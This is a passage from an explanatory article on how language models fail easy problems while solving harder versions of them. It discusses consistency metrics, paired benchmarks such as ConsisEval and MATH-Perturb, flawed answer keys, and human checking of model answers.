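If an easy problem leaks and *e* rises by Δ, the numerator of CS increases by Δ × *h* and the denominator stays the same, so CS can only go up. If the easy problem of pair 1 leaked to model B and raised its solve rate on that problem from 40% to 100%, model B's CS would rise from 0.64 to 1.00.

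If a hard question leaks and *h* rises by Δ, the numerator increases by *e* × Δ and the denominator by Δ. This moves CS towards that pair's *e*, so CS falls if *e* is below it and rises if *e* is above it. On average, *e* equals easy accuracy, which was below CS for the models tested, so a leaked hard question usually lowers the score. Suppose the hard problem in pair 3 leaks to model A and *h* for that pair rises from 0 to 0.5. CS then falls from 1.00 to (1.5 + 0.2) / 2.0 = 0.85, even though the model hasn't become worse at any problem.

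This average probably understates the effect of leaked hard questions. A leak can raise *h* most in pairs where *h* was low, and the model tends to be weaker at the easy problems in those pairs too.

Yang and colleagues think that test questions leaking into training data makes the models look more consistent than they are, because the easy questions had been public for years and the hard ones were new. They cite OpenAI's finding that 25% of HumanEval was in GPT-4's training data. But they also said they would publish the hard questions, so models trained later may have seen both. Many of the hard math problems also repeat the text of the easy ones almost word for word, so a model that remembers an easy problem may have an advantage on the hard one too.

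Faulty questions also affect CS differently depending on whether they are the easy or the hard question in a pair. If the answer key of an easy question is wrong, a model that solves both problems appears to have failed the easy one. If the key of a hard question is wrong, the model appears never to solve it, and the pair is not counted in the score.

A few wrong answer keys could account for all of a strong model's measured inconsistency. GPT-4 Turbo solved 92.8% of the hard math problems and had a CS of 96.8%. If the keys were wrong for the easy problems in nine of the 298 pairs, and the model always solved both problems in those pairs, that would explain the missing 3.2 percentage points. We don't know how many easy questions in ConsisEval are faulty. The question about Jen's travel costs, whose official answer is only one of two reasonable ones, would have the same effect as a wrong key.

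Hardy and colleagues look for faulty questions with a method that resembles a search for Guttman errors. They compare the results of many models on every pair of questions in a benchmark. If both questions measure the same ability, the models that do better on one should also do better on the other. A question that often breaks this pattern goes to the top of a list for human reviewers. Hardy and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks in which reviewers had already identified bad questions, including GSM8K, the source of ConsisEval's easy math problems.

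This method can't show why a question breaks the pattern. An easy question that strong models answer incorrectly looks the same as one with a wrong answer key, so someone has to read the question before blaming the model or the benchmark.

### Counting inverted outcomes

A simpler measure is the share of pairs in which the model solves the hard problem but fails the easy one. Yu and colleagues sorted their programming pairs by whether a model passed both problems, only one or neither.

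The evaluation used one answer per problem, and the open models always chose the most probable next piece of text instead of drawing it at random. This removes random variation, but it doesn't measure the probability that a model solves a problem. A model that solves an easy problem nine times out of ten in normal use may still fail it when it always chooses the most probable piece, and the pair may then appear inverted, with the harder problem solved and the easier one failed.

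The share of inverted outcomes is closely related to CS:

share of inverted outcomes = hard accuracy × (1 − CS)

In the example, the share of inverted outcomes is 0 for model A and 0.5 × 0.36 = 18% for model B. But the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. On ConsisEval's programming pairs, CS was 88% for GPT-4 Turbo and 43% for Baichuan2-7B, a small Chinese model, but the share of inverted outcomes was about 10% for GPT-4 Turbo and 5% for Baichuan2-7B. Baichuan2-7B solved less than 9% of the hard problems, so it rarely had the chance to solve a hard problem and fail its easy version.

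Yang and colleagues write that a higher CS means people are less likely to encounter inconsistency when they use a model. This is true if people count only the cases where the model solved the hard problem. But someone who gave both problems to both models would see inverted outcomes about twice as often with GPT-4 Turbo.

The share of inverted outcomes makes a weak model look consistent because the model rarely solves hard problems. CS corrects for this, but a weak model's CS is based on very little evidence. Given its success probabilities, Baichuan2-7B would solve only about 14 of the 164 hard programming problems on average, so a few pairs can change its score considerably.

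Neither measure can distinguish reversed pairs from inversions that happen by chance. Suppose two more models, C and D, each have the same success probabilities on every pair.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem | CS | Inverted outcomes | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 20% | None |
| Model D | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 5% | All |

In every pair, Model D is worse at the easy problem than at the hard one, while Model C is better at the easy one. Model D still has the higher CS and fewer inverted outcomes, because Model C often fails easy problems by chance.

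CS is the relevant measure for someone who has just seen a model solve a hard problem and wants to know whether to trust it with the easy version, and it correctly favors model D. But CS is misleading here if a researcher wants to know whether making a problem easier can make a model worse at it. Only the success probabilities of the individual pairs show that this happens with model D and not with model C.

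## How often paired tests find it, and how this changes with model strength

Yang and colleagues ran ConsisEval on 19 models from 2023 and 2024. These models are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so their scores don't show how current models perform. The table gives the scores of seven of the 19 models, in percent. The number in a name such as Llama3-70B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

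| Model | Programming: hard accuracy | Easy accuracy | CS | RCS | Math: hard accuracy | Easy accuracy | CS | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.8 | 85.5 | 88.1 | 34.8 | 92.8 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 54.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.0 | 81.1 | 85.5 | 35.1 | 93.7 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 69.2 | 73.9 | 84.3 | 50.2 | 80.8 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 64.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.3 | 71.4 | 81.2 | 56.1 | 65.6 | 86.9 | 90.7 | 40.8 |
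| Llama3-8B | 41.7 | 53.6 | 71.4 | 59.7 | 38.3 | 77.8 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Llama2-70B | 20.7 | 34.5 | 74.7 | 81.5 | 23.2 | 70.5 | 83.7 | 66.9 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 8.8 | 12.4 | 43.0 | 72.7 | 5.0 | 28.4 | 50.1 | 76.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average CS across programming, math and instruction following, at 92.2%. Llama3-70B (91.9%) and Claude 3 Opus (91.8%) were just behind, and Baichuan2-7B was last at 51.0%. The order of the top models means little, because the best four in math are within 0.3 percentage points of one another, and a single pair out of the 298 can change a score by about that much.

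Depending on the model, the hard problem was solved and the easy one failed in 4% to 13% of programming pairs, 2% to 6% of math pairs, and 4% to 8% of instruction-following pairs, calculated as hard accuracy × (1 − CS). In all three fields, the rate was highest for a model that solved about 60% of the hard problems. Rates are lower for weaker models because they rarely solve the hard problem, and for stronger models because they rarely fail the easy one.

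### Accuracy explains most of the rise in CS

Yang and colleagues report that stronger models are usually more consistent. On programming, the Kendall rank correlation between hard accuracy and CS was 0.801. To calculate it, we check whether the model with the higher hard accuracy in each pair also has the higher CS. Among the 171 possible pairs of the 19 models, this is true for 154 and false for 17, so the correlation is (154 − 17) / 171 = 0.801.

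The correlation of 0.801 is not evidence that stronger models are more consistent than their accuracy alone would make them. If each model's results on easy and hard problems were unrelated, CS would equal easy accuracy, and the correlation would be even higher, at 0.95, because the order of models by hard accuracy differs from their order by easy accuracy for only four pairs.

Llama2-70B is involved in five of the 17 disagreements. It solved half as many hard programming problems as Llama3-8B, but its CS was higher. It solved 34.5% of the easy programming problems overall, and 74.7% of those whose hard version it also solved. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 85.5% and 88.1%. So knowing that Llama2-70B solved the hard problem greatly raises the estimated chance that it solved the easy one, while for GPT-4 Turbo that chance was already high and barely changes.

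RCS reflects this difference. Of the 19 models, Llama2-70B has the highest RCS on programming (81.5%) and GPT-4 Turbo has the lowest (34.8%). Yang and colleagues conclude that Llama2-70B is notably consistent for its ability and that GPT-4 Turbo could improve considerably. But GPT-4 Turbo is still more reliable on the easy version of a hard problem it has solved, failing 12% of the time compared with 25% for Llama2-70B.

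In programming, RCS clearly falls as models get stronger, with a Kendall correlation of −0.66 between RCS and accuracy on hard problems. There is no clear trend in math (−0.20) or instruction following (0.03).

Even the decline on programming may be partly an artifact. Yang and colleagues stopped sampling early for the strongest models, which probably lowers their RCS. Among the eleven small models that made all twenty attempts, the correlation shrinks to −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Faulty easy problems would also lower RCS more for strong models, because such problems make up a larger share of those models' failures.

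In math, Claude 3 Opus has an RCS of 0.6%, compared with 54.4% for GPT-4 Turbo, although their CS values differ by only 0.2 points. Yang and colleagues mention these two models as an exception to the rule that stronger models are more consistent, but the 0.2-point difference is smaller than the effect of a single pair of problems on CS.

A few problems can change RCS a lot when a model solves nearly everything. Suppose Claude 3 Opus never solves three of the hard math problems but always solves their easy versions. If it started failing those three easy versions every time, it would be a worse model, and no more likely to fail an easy problem after solving the hard one. But its RCS would rise from 0.6% to about 60%, because more of its failures on easy problems would be in pairs where it also fails the hard one.

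The share of a model's easy failures that are inconsistent, meaning the model solves the harder problem in the pair, clearly rises with strength. GPT-4 Turbo fails 14.5% of its attempts at easy programming problems. When it tries both problems in a pair, it fails the easy one and solves the hard one 9.6% of the time, so about two-thirds of its easy failures are inconsistent. For Llama2-70B, the share is 8%. In math, the share is more than three-quarters for GPT-4 Turbo and over 90% for Claude 3 Opus.

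A strong model doesn't need any special weakness to fail an easy problem and solve its harder version. If a model solves 94% of the hard problems, and its failures on the easy ones are unrelated to which hard ones it solves, then about 94% of those failures will come with a correct answer to the hard version. As models improve, they fail fewer easy problems, but each remaining failure is more likely to be on a problem whose harder version the model solved.

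### Competition problems with a harder twin

Most of ConsisEval's math was already easy for the best models of 2024. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started with 279 harder problems, all from level 5, the most difficult level of the MATH set of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students with strong backgrounds in math wrote two new versions of each problem.

The simple version changes something inessential, usually a number, so the original method still works. The hard version changes the problem so that the original method fails and the solver needs harder mathematics. Both versions had to stay as close as possible to the original wording but have a different answer.

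In one original problem, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups of three are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the first and second presenters must be neighbors, as must the second and third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two, which reduces the probability to 1/36.

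In this example, solving the original problem and dividing by three gives the hard answer, but the rules didn't require the hard version to include the original. In another hard version, the annotators replaced 4 and 2 with 9 and 3 in the equation ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down, and asked for the smallest solution instead of all solutions. The original has two cases, even and odd numbers, while the new one has three, and solving one doesn't involve solving the other. The order of difficulty in *MATH-Perturb* is therefore an expert judgement, which supports a weaker inference than if every hard problem included the original.

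The judgement was right on average, since all 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested scored lower on the hard versions than on the originals, by 5 to 32 percentage points. A second annotator checked every answer, and the researchers also reviewed every problem where OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. Wrong keys are therefore a less likely explanation for strong models' failures here than in ConsisEval.

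Huang and colleagues sorted the results on each set of three problems into four cases. A model counts as solving the easier problems if it solves either the original or the simple version. The table gives each case as a percentage of the 279 sets. The last column gives the percentage of solved hard versions for which the model failed both easier versions. The first three models are reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

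| Model | Easier and hard solved | None solved | Only easier solved | Only hard solved | Both easier failed, among hard solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 78.1 | 1.4 | 20.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 76.0 | 1.8 | 20.1 | 2.2 | 3 |
| o1-preview | 69.5 | 3.6 | 24.0 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.1 | 3.9 | 29.0 | 3.9 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.0 | 10.0 | 33.3 | 4.7 | 8 |
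| GPT-4o | 33.7 | 20.1 | 40.5 | 5.7 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.5 | 20.1 | 41.2 | 7.2 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.9 | 25.1 | 47.7 | 5.4 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 17.6 | 35.5 | 38.0 | 9.0 | 34 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 14.0 | 42.3 | 40.5 | 3.2 | 19 |
| Mathstral-7B | 10.0 | 48.8 | 36.6 | 4.7 | 32 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.9 | 57.7 | 28.0 | 6.5 | 45 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 9.0 | 49.5 | 36.9 | 4.7 | 34 |
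| Gemma-2-9B | 7.9 | 58.8 | 29.4 | 3.9 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 2.5 | 25 |
| MAmmoTH2-8B | 3.2 | 72.0 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 57 |
| MetaMath-13B | 2.2 | 71.3 | 22.9 | 3.6 | 63 |

The inconsistent case, in which a model solves only the hard version, occurs for every model, at a rate below 10%. It is most common for Claude 3 Opus, with 25 sets, and least common for o1-mini, with one. As with ConsisEval, weak models have low rates partly because they solve few hard problems. MetaMath-13B solved 16 hard versions in total, and in ten of those sets the hard version was the only one it solved.

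Huang and colleagues inspected these cases by hand and attribute them to a mismatch between the annotators' sense of difficulty and the models' abilities. This is plausible, since people and models often disagree about which problems are hard, but chance could also produce many of these cases because the table counts only one answer per problem. A model that solves each of the two easier versions 70% of the time and the hard one 50% of the time is better at the easier versions, as expected, yet it will solve only the hard one in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 4.5% of attempts. Most models in the table have rates near that figure.

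Huang and colleagues ran two of the hard problems twenty times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the seating problem in half of its attempts, and o1-mini solved the equation in three-quarters, so a single answer can give a wrong impression of what a model can solve. Both problems were examples of the models' mistakes, so their results probably vary more than those of most problems. To tell reversed pairs from bad luck, someone would have to run all three versions in each inconsistent set many times.

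Reasoning models solved only the hard version in about 2% of sets, compared with 6% for the six large models without reasoning training. But they also failed fewer of the easier problems, so they had fewer chances to show this inconsistency. To account for this, we can calculate how often a model would solve only the hard version if its results on the easier and hard versions were unrelated.

Claude 3 Opus failed both easier versions in 124 sets and solved 74 hard versions. If these results were unrelated, it would solve only the hard version in about 124 × 74 / 279 = 33 sets. It did so in 25, about three-quarters as many. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 11 sets, compared with an expected 15, and its reasoning version, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, did so in six, compared with an expected nine. These ratios are similar, so the reasoning version's lower rate seems to come from its higher accuracy.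 Only o1-mini looks different, with one set compared with an expected four, but those numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

When these models failed both easier versions of a problem, the stronger ones also solved the hard version in a larger share of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking failed both easier versions in only 11 sets but solved the hard version in six of them. Claude 3 Opus failed both in 124 sets and solved the hard version in a fifth of them.

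### Questions taken apart into simpler ones

ConsisEval and *MATH-Perturb* both start with a problem and make it harder. *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with 91 college-level science and math questions and breaks them into simpler ones. GPT-4 Turbo broke each question into questions about how to apply the relevant knowledge, then broke those into questions about basic facts and concepts. For example, explaining why one kind of neural network trains faster than another requires comparing activation functions, which requires knowing what an activation function is. Removing duplicates left 1,480 simpler questions.

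The answers were explanations several sentences long, so GPT-4 Turbo graded them from 1 to 5. Ko and colleagues call it a backward discrepancy when a model's grade on a simpler question is lower than its average grade on the deeper questions built on it. They calculate its size by dividing the difference by four, the largest possible gap. If the deeper questions average 5 and the simpler one gets 3, the discrepancy is 0.5. If the simpler one's grade is at least as high as the average, the discrepancy is zero. They included only cases where the deeper questions averaged more than 4, so that the model had answered them well.

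The average discrepancy fell from 0.134 for Llama 2 7B to 0.079 for Llama 2 70B, and from 0.075 for Llama 3 8B to 0.044 for Llama 3 70B. For Llama 3 8B, 23% of the simpler questions got a lower grade than the deeper ones, by 1.3 grades on average. The opposite discrepancy, where the deeper question got the lower grade, was more common (41%) but smaller (0.9 grades).

The 23% rate is much higher than most rates of inverted outcomes in ConsisEval, but its criterion is weaker, since a simpler question counts even if its answer was good and the deeper answer was only slightly better. Strong models also get grades near the maximum, which limits the size of their discrepancies. Llama 3 70B, for example, averaged 4.75 out of 5. As with CS, better answers overall can account for at least part of the improvement with model size.

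Answering the deeper question also doesn't always require being able to answer the simpler ones. Ko and colleagues required the simpler questions to cover everything needed for the deeper one, and human annotators found that 83.5% of the relations they checked fully met this standard. But a set of questions that covers everything needed can also include unnecessary ones. In one case, both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B explained well why continued fractions matter for describing tangles, a topic in knot theory, but couldn't correctly describe how to construct a tangle for a given number. A student who had read a chapter's introduction but skipped the exercises could easily do the same.

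The wording of sub-questions can also mislead. *Operadic consistency* (2026) compares a model's direct answer to a question with the answer it reaches in steps, and treats a disagreement as a warning of an error. In one example, the model correctly answered "Greek mythology" to the full question. When it worked in steps, it correctly named Sicyon as the birthplace of Eutychides, but it took the next, open-ended step as a question about geography and answered "Corinthia". That step had two reasonable readings, so the answer is weak evidence that the model solved the whole but failed a part. The paper counts the example as a false alarm.

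### Hard puzzles made trivial

To make the most striking pairs, researchers take a famous puzzle that models can solve and change a few words so that the answer becomes obvious. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, a 2025 paper, calls the altered puzzles "unpuzzles".

 

In one of them, all 12 coins are counterfeit, so the puzzle requires none of the original's careful reasoning about every possible result of weighing them.

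These pairs show that such failures exist, but not how common they are. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, people writing unpuzzles were told to check that large models still gave the old solution and to try another change if the models didn't. A high failure rate on the finished set is partly a result of this selection. The writers were also told to use puzzles that every language model knows, so a model may solve the hard version from memory. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) uses a similar design, with riddles and logic puzzles whose altered versions are as trivial as possible.

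Reasoning models can fail these puzzles too. Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle asks how a population grows from a single pair. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model without reasoning training answered correctly, but a reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual Fibonacci growth. This single example doesn't show which kind of model fails more often.

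### Newer models

There seem to be no published results on easy-hard pairs for the strongest models of 2026, and no rerun of ConsisEval on models from 2025 or later. The leaderboard on Huang and colleagues' project page includes later reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these are from early 2025.

Some newer studies pair easier and harder problems but report only average scores. *RIDE* (2025), for example, compares 23 models on math problems and harder rewrites of them. The averages still limit how many pairs can be inverted, meaning that the model solves the harder problem but fails the easier one, because every inverted pair includes a failure on the easier problem. On one set, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 93.3% of the originals and 86.7% of the rewrites, so at most 6.7% of its pairs were inverted. On another set, it solved all the originals and all the rewrites, so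 no pairs were inverted.

The limit is less useful for weaker models. On the first set, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 76.7% of the originals and 76.7% of the rewrites, so the share of pairs in which it solved only the rewrite could be anywhere from 0% to 23.3%.

*Classroom Final Exam* (2026) comes closer to a test of sub-questions on a recent model. It splits the solutions of exam problems into steps, each with its own question and checkable answer, and examines Google's Gemini 3 Flash in detail. It plots how often the model answers individual steps correctly, and how often it reaches the final answer when given some of the steps. To measure hard-easy inconsistency, we would need to know how often the model fails a step asked separately after solving the whole problem without help.

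The limit from *RIDE* also means we would learn little about today's models from the old benchmarks. If a model solves 99% of ConsisEval's easy math problems, it can fail the easy problem and solve the hard one in at most 1% of pairs, and wrong answer keys could explain most of those cases. A useful test for such a model needs easy problems that it still sometimes fails.

### The missing human baseline

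Whether any of these rates is high is hard to judge without knowing how people would do. Yang and colleagues assumed a human CS of 100%. They didn't test people because carelessness varies from person to person and answering all the questions would take too long. Huang and colleagues had people write the problems and judge their difficulty, but they report no human scores. None of the other paired tests described here includes a measured human CS either.

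Suppose a person has all the necessary skills but carelessly slips on one easy problem in 25, regardless of how they do on the hard ones. Their CS would be 96%, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 96.8% in math. To score as low as GPT-4 Turbo's 88.1% in programming, they would have to slip on about one easy problem in eight. So GPT-4 Turbo may already have been as consistent as a careful person on grade-school math, but this seems less likely for programming, unless faulty problems account for many of its failures.

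A human test wouldn't need to cover all 732 pairs. If volunteers solved 200 hard problems between them and also solved the easy versions of 190, their CS would be 95%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. But volunteers would remember their earlier work, so someone who had just worked out how many windows John's houses have would already know the number of bedrooms. The two questions would need enough time and enough other problems between them that the volunteer had to solve the easy one from scratch.

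## Errors on easy tasks across the whole range of difficulty

Easy-hard pairs take a lot of work to make, and each pair covers only two levels of difficulty. Researchers can instead cover the whole range with a set of problems rated by difficulty. They group the problems by rating and plot the share of each group that a model gets right. The plot shows whether there is a level of difficulty below which the model never fails, in which case people can trust it with anything easier.

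### Thirty-two models on five kinds of task

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) includes such plots for ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience project. The models date from 2020 to 2023, and GPT-4 was the strongest, so the results don't cover newer models.

The models did five kinds of task. The numbers in brackets are difficulty ratings, meaning the percentage of people expected to fail.

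| Task | Measure of difficulty | Easier example | Harder example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35) | A 22-digit number plus a 20-digit one (99) |
| Unscrambling a word | Number of letters | "efe" (18) | "elmtweoascnednkg" (97) |
| Naming the largest city near another city | How little known the other city is | Within 27 km of Toronto (92) | Within 39 km of Akil (100) |
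| Multiple-choice science | Human ratings | What light does in a diamond (37) | Missing reagents in a chemical synthesis (100) |
| Editing or reformatting text | Length of the text and amount of change | Extracting the domain from an email address (39) | Listing a patient's drugs alphabetically (65) |

The ratings come from a survey of what people expect to find difficult. For most tasks, Zhou and colleagues looked for a feature that matched these expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum, and converted it into a percentage.

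The researchers gave every model each problem in 15 wordings, taken from or inspired by textbooks, exams and websites. The models always chose the most probable next piece of text, so the researchers used these wordings in place of repeated attempts. A program sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer is a refusal, an evasion, or text that doesn't answer the question.

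Models generally got fewer problems right as the problems got harder for people. The correlation was high except for the BLOOM models on addition. People's sense of difficulty is therefore useful for predicting how often these models fail on average.

The models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. Even on the easiest problems, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty. Compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 improved mainly on medium and hard problems, with no clear improvement on easy ones.

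Stronger models' advantage can be as large on easy problems as on hard ones. In the Spelling Bee study, Tuck and Verma found that the commercial models led the open ones by about the same margin in all four quarters of the difficulty range.

Some of the "easy" problems also weren't easy. All three city questions that Zhou and colleagues print have ratings above 91, so most people would expect to fail them too. Errors on short sums are more surprising and closer to the inconsistency that pairs of problems measure, because a sum with many carries requires the same steps as a sum with few.

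### Flatter curves without new errors

Zhou and colleagues summarize each curve with a number called difficulty concordance. It measures how close the curve is to Guttman's step, in which a model solves every problem up to some difficulty and none above it. For an S-shaped curve, concordance depends on the steepest slope. Concordance can be low even when accuracy and difficulty are perfectly correlated, as when a model's accuracy falls steadily from 60% on the easiest problems to 40% on the hardest.

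The models trained to follow instructions were right more often than the raw models and less sensitive to wording, but they had lower difficulty concordance. That lower concordance is part of the evidence for the claim that newer models are "less reliable". However, concordance can fall without any new errors on easy problems, as these two invented models show.

| Success probability | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
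|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Newer model | 90% | 80% | 50% |

The newer model is at least as good at every level, but its curve is flatter. If we pick an easy and a hard problem at random, the older model solves only the hard one 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and the newer one does so 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of the time. People would see this surprising combination five times as often with the newer model, although both models fail easy problems at the same rate.

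Whether the newer model is less reliable depends on how people check its answers. It makes fewer mistakes, so it is better for someone who can check every answer. But its mistakes are harder to predict for someone who decides what to check by how difficult a problem looks. Zhou and colleagues use "reliability" to mean this kind of predictability.

### Wrong answers that people accept

Raw models often failed obviously, by writing something that wasn't an answer. Instruction-trained models gave plausible wrong answers instead, and avoidant answers almost disappeared with GPT-4. Avoidance also rarely increased much with difficulty, so a model's willingness to answer was a poor guide to whether it could solve the problem.

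In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' outputs and asked them to judge each as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, even to questions that people consider easy. Easy sums and a wider range of anagrams were the only tasks on which both the models and the people checking them made few errors. These answers are easy to check. For example, someone who can't unscramble a word can still compare the letters of a proposed answer with those in the puzzle.

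Rewording the prompts didn't eliminate errors on easy problems. Some wordings produced fewer errors than average on hard problems but more on easy ones, so choosing a wording for its results on hard problems could increase errors on easy ones.

The study didn't include models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published examples from four newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. For each model, they show two cases where it solved a very hard problem but failed a much simpler one of the same kind. For example, o1-preview unscrambled the 19 letters of "electroluminescence", but when given "myyum" it answered "mummy" instead of "yummy".

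These are anecdotes that the researchers chose to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs. Anagrams are also a poor substitute for pairs in which the harder task includes the easier one, because unscrambling a long word doesn't include unscrambling a short one. A long word has more letters to rearrange, but there are fewer similar words to confuse it with.

### Errors in the answer key

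Some errors on easy questions come from faults in the questions. One easy science question in the paper by Zhou and colleagues asks what shining a light through a diamond can do. Two of the options are "make a lot of bright lights shine" and "summon a brilliant wave of colour". Both are defensible, so a model can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) re-examined questions from 15 older benchmarks to find out how common such faults are. Models already scored near the maximum on many of these benchmarks, and researchers tended to blame the remaining errors on bad questions.

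Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several strong models and inspected by hand every question that at least one got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. For example, one GSM8K problem starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "each of the twenty stalls". They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks because a perfect score should be possible on them.

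Of the 300 sampled GSM8K questions, 26 were removed and one more had a wrong answer. Among the text benchmarks, the faults were worst in reading comprehension, where 86 of 250 SQuAD2.0 questions were removed. One of these was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

They then compared the average number of model errors before and after cleaning. For some of the benchmarks, the table shows the share of the original errors that disappeared.

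| Benchmark | Type of question | Errors caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | Very simple math problems | 93% |
| HotPotQA | Reading comprehension | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 | Reading comprehension | 82% |
| SVAMP | Simple math problems | 77% |
| TabFact | Facts in tables | 75% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math problems | 48% |
| Winograd | What a pronoun refers to | 10% |
| MMLU | High-school math | 5% |

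Flaws in the benchmark questions or answers caused more than half of the errors on eight of the 14 benchmarks for which this share was reported. The share tended to be larger for easier math problems. This makes sense, because strong models rarely fail the easiest problems for any other reason.

The GSM8K result matters for ConsisEval, which takes its easy math problems from GSM8K. GPT-4 Turbo failed about 11 of those 298 problems. If faults in the benchmark caused 48% of these failures too, only about six were the model's own errors. The share caused by faults could be lower in ConsisEval, because Yang and colleagues used only three-step problems and their annotators may have noticed some faults.

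Careful curation doesn't remove every fault. *The Shared Word* checked its Dutch puzzles by hand and discarded those with more than one obvious answer, but when it later examined wrong answers, it still found seven puzzles with other acceptable solutions.

Faults are also common in much harder tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. On the three that take their questions from public sources, they reviewed questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed 148 of the 152 failures to the benchmark or its grading program, and four to the model. In one case, the program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

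Such faults can make a model appear to do better on a harder test than on an easier one. GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored 26.5% on PHYBench, whose problems go up to the level of the Physics Olympiad, and 61.0% on CMT-Benchmark, which covers advanced condensed matter theory. After Ansari and colleagues corrected the grading and repaired or removed bad questions, it scored 90.2% on PHYBench and 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark.

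The corrected scores may be somewhat too high on the benchmarks where the physicists examined only failures. They would have missed any questions that the model got "right" only because its answer matched a wrong key.

### Mistakes that remain after cleaning

Models still made real mistakes on the cleaned benchmarks. Vendrow and colleagues tested 24 models and model versions that were current in January 2025. The table shows how many questions some of them failed, with the total number of questions in brackets. The first six benchmarks are mathematical and run roughly from easiest to hardest.

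| Model | SingleOp (150) | SingleEq (100) | MultiArith (171) | SVAMP (273) | GSM8K (274) | High-school math (268) | Winograd (195) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 28 | 8 |
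| GPT-4o (August) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 22 |
| Mistral Small | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 19 | 62 | 39 |

Eleven of the 24 models made no mistakes on the three easiest math benchmarks, which have 421 questions in total. So for very simple word problems, some models from early 2025 did have the error-free range that Zhou and colleagues had looked for but not found. A model that makes no mistakes on 421 questions could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.7%.

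Every model tested failed at least one GSM8K question and at least three Winograd questions. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the model must decide what "it" refers to. Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, wrongly chose the pen instead of the coffee.

For most models in the table, math errors generally increase with difficulty. o3-mini failed two of 171 MultiArith problems and two of 268 high-school problems, a slightly higher rate on the easier test. But with so few errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. The models' outputs were also partly random, so another run would give somewhat different counts.

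Some of the mistakes were repeatable. Three models failed more than 85% of a set of new questions asking which of two events happened second, because they named the first event instead. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a number that was already whole. In one problem, 67 classrooms of 66 students go on a trip in buses with six seats each. The model correctly divided the 4,422 students by six to get 737, then rounded it up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this error 20% of the time.

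Making models larger seems to help close the gap between what they can do and what they can do reliably. In Vendrow and colleagues' counts, averaged over types of task, Llama 3.1 405B failed 1.9% of questions and the smaller Llama 3.1 70B failed 4.0%. They conclude, however, that the gap is wide and that making models larger doesn't seem to close it.

Their method also misses some faults. If every model gave the official answer to a bad question, nobody inspected the question, and those answers still count as successes.

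### Comparing models and people on the same questions

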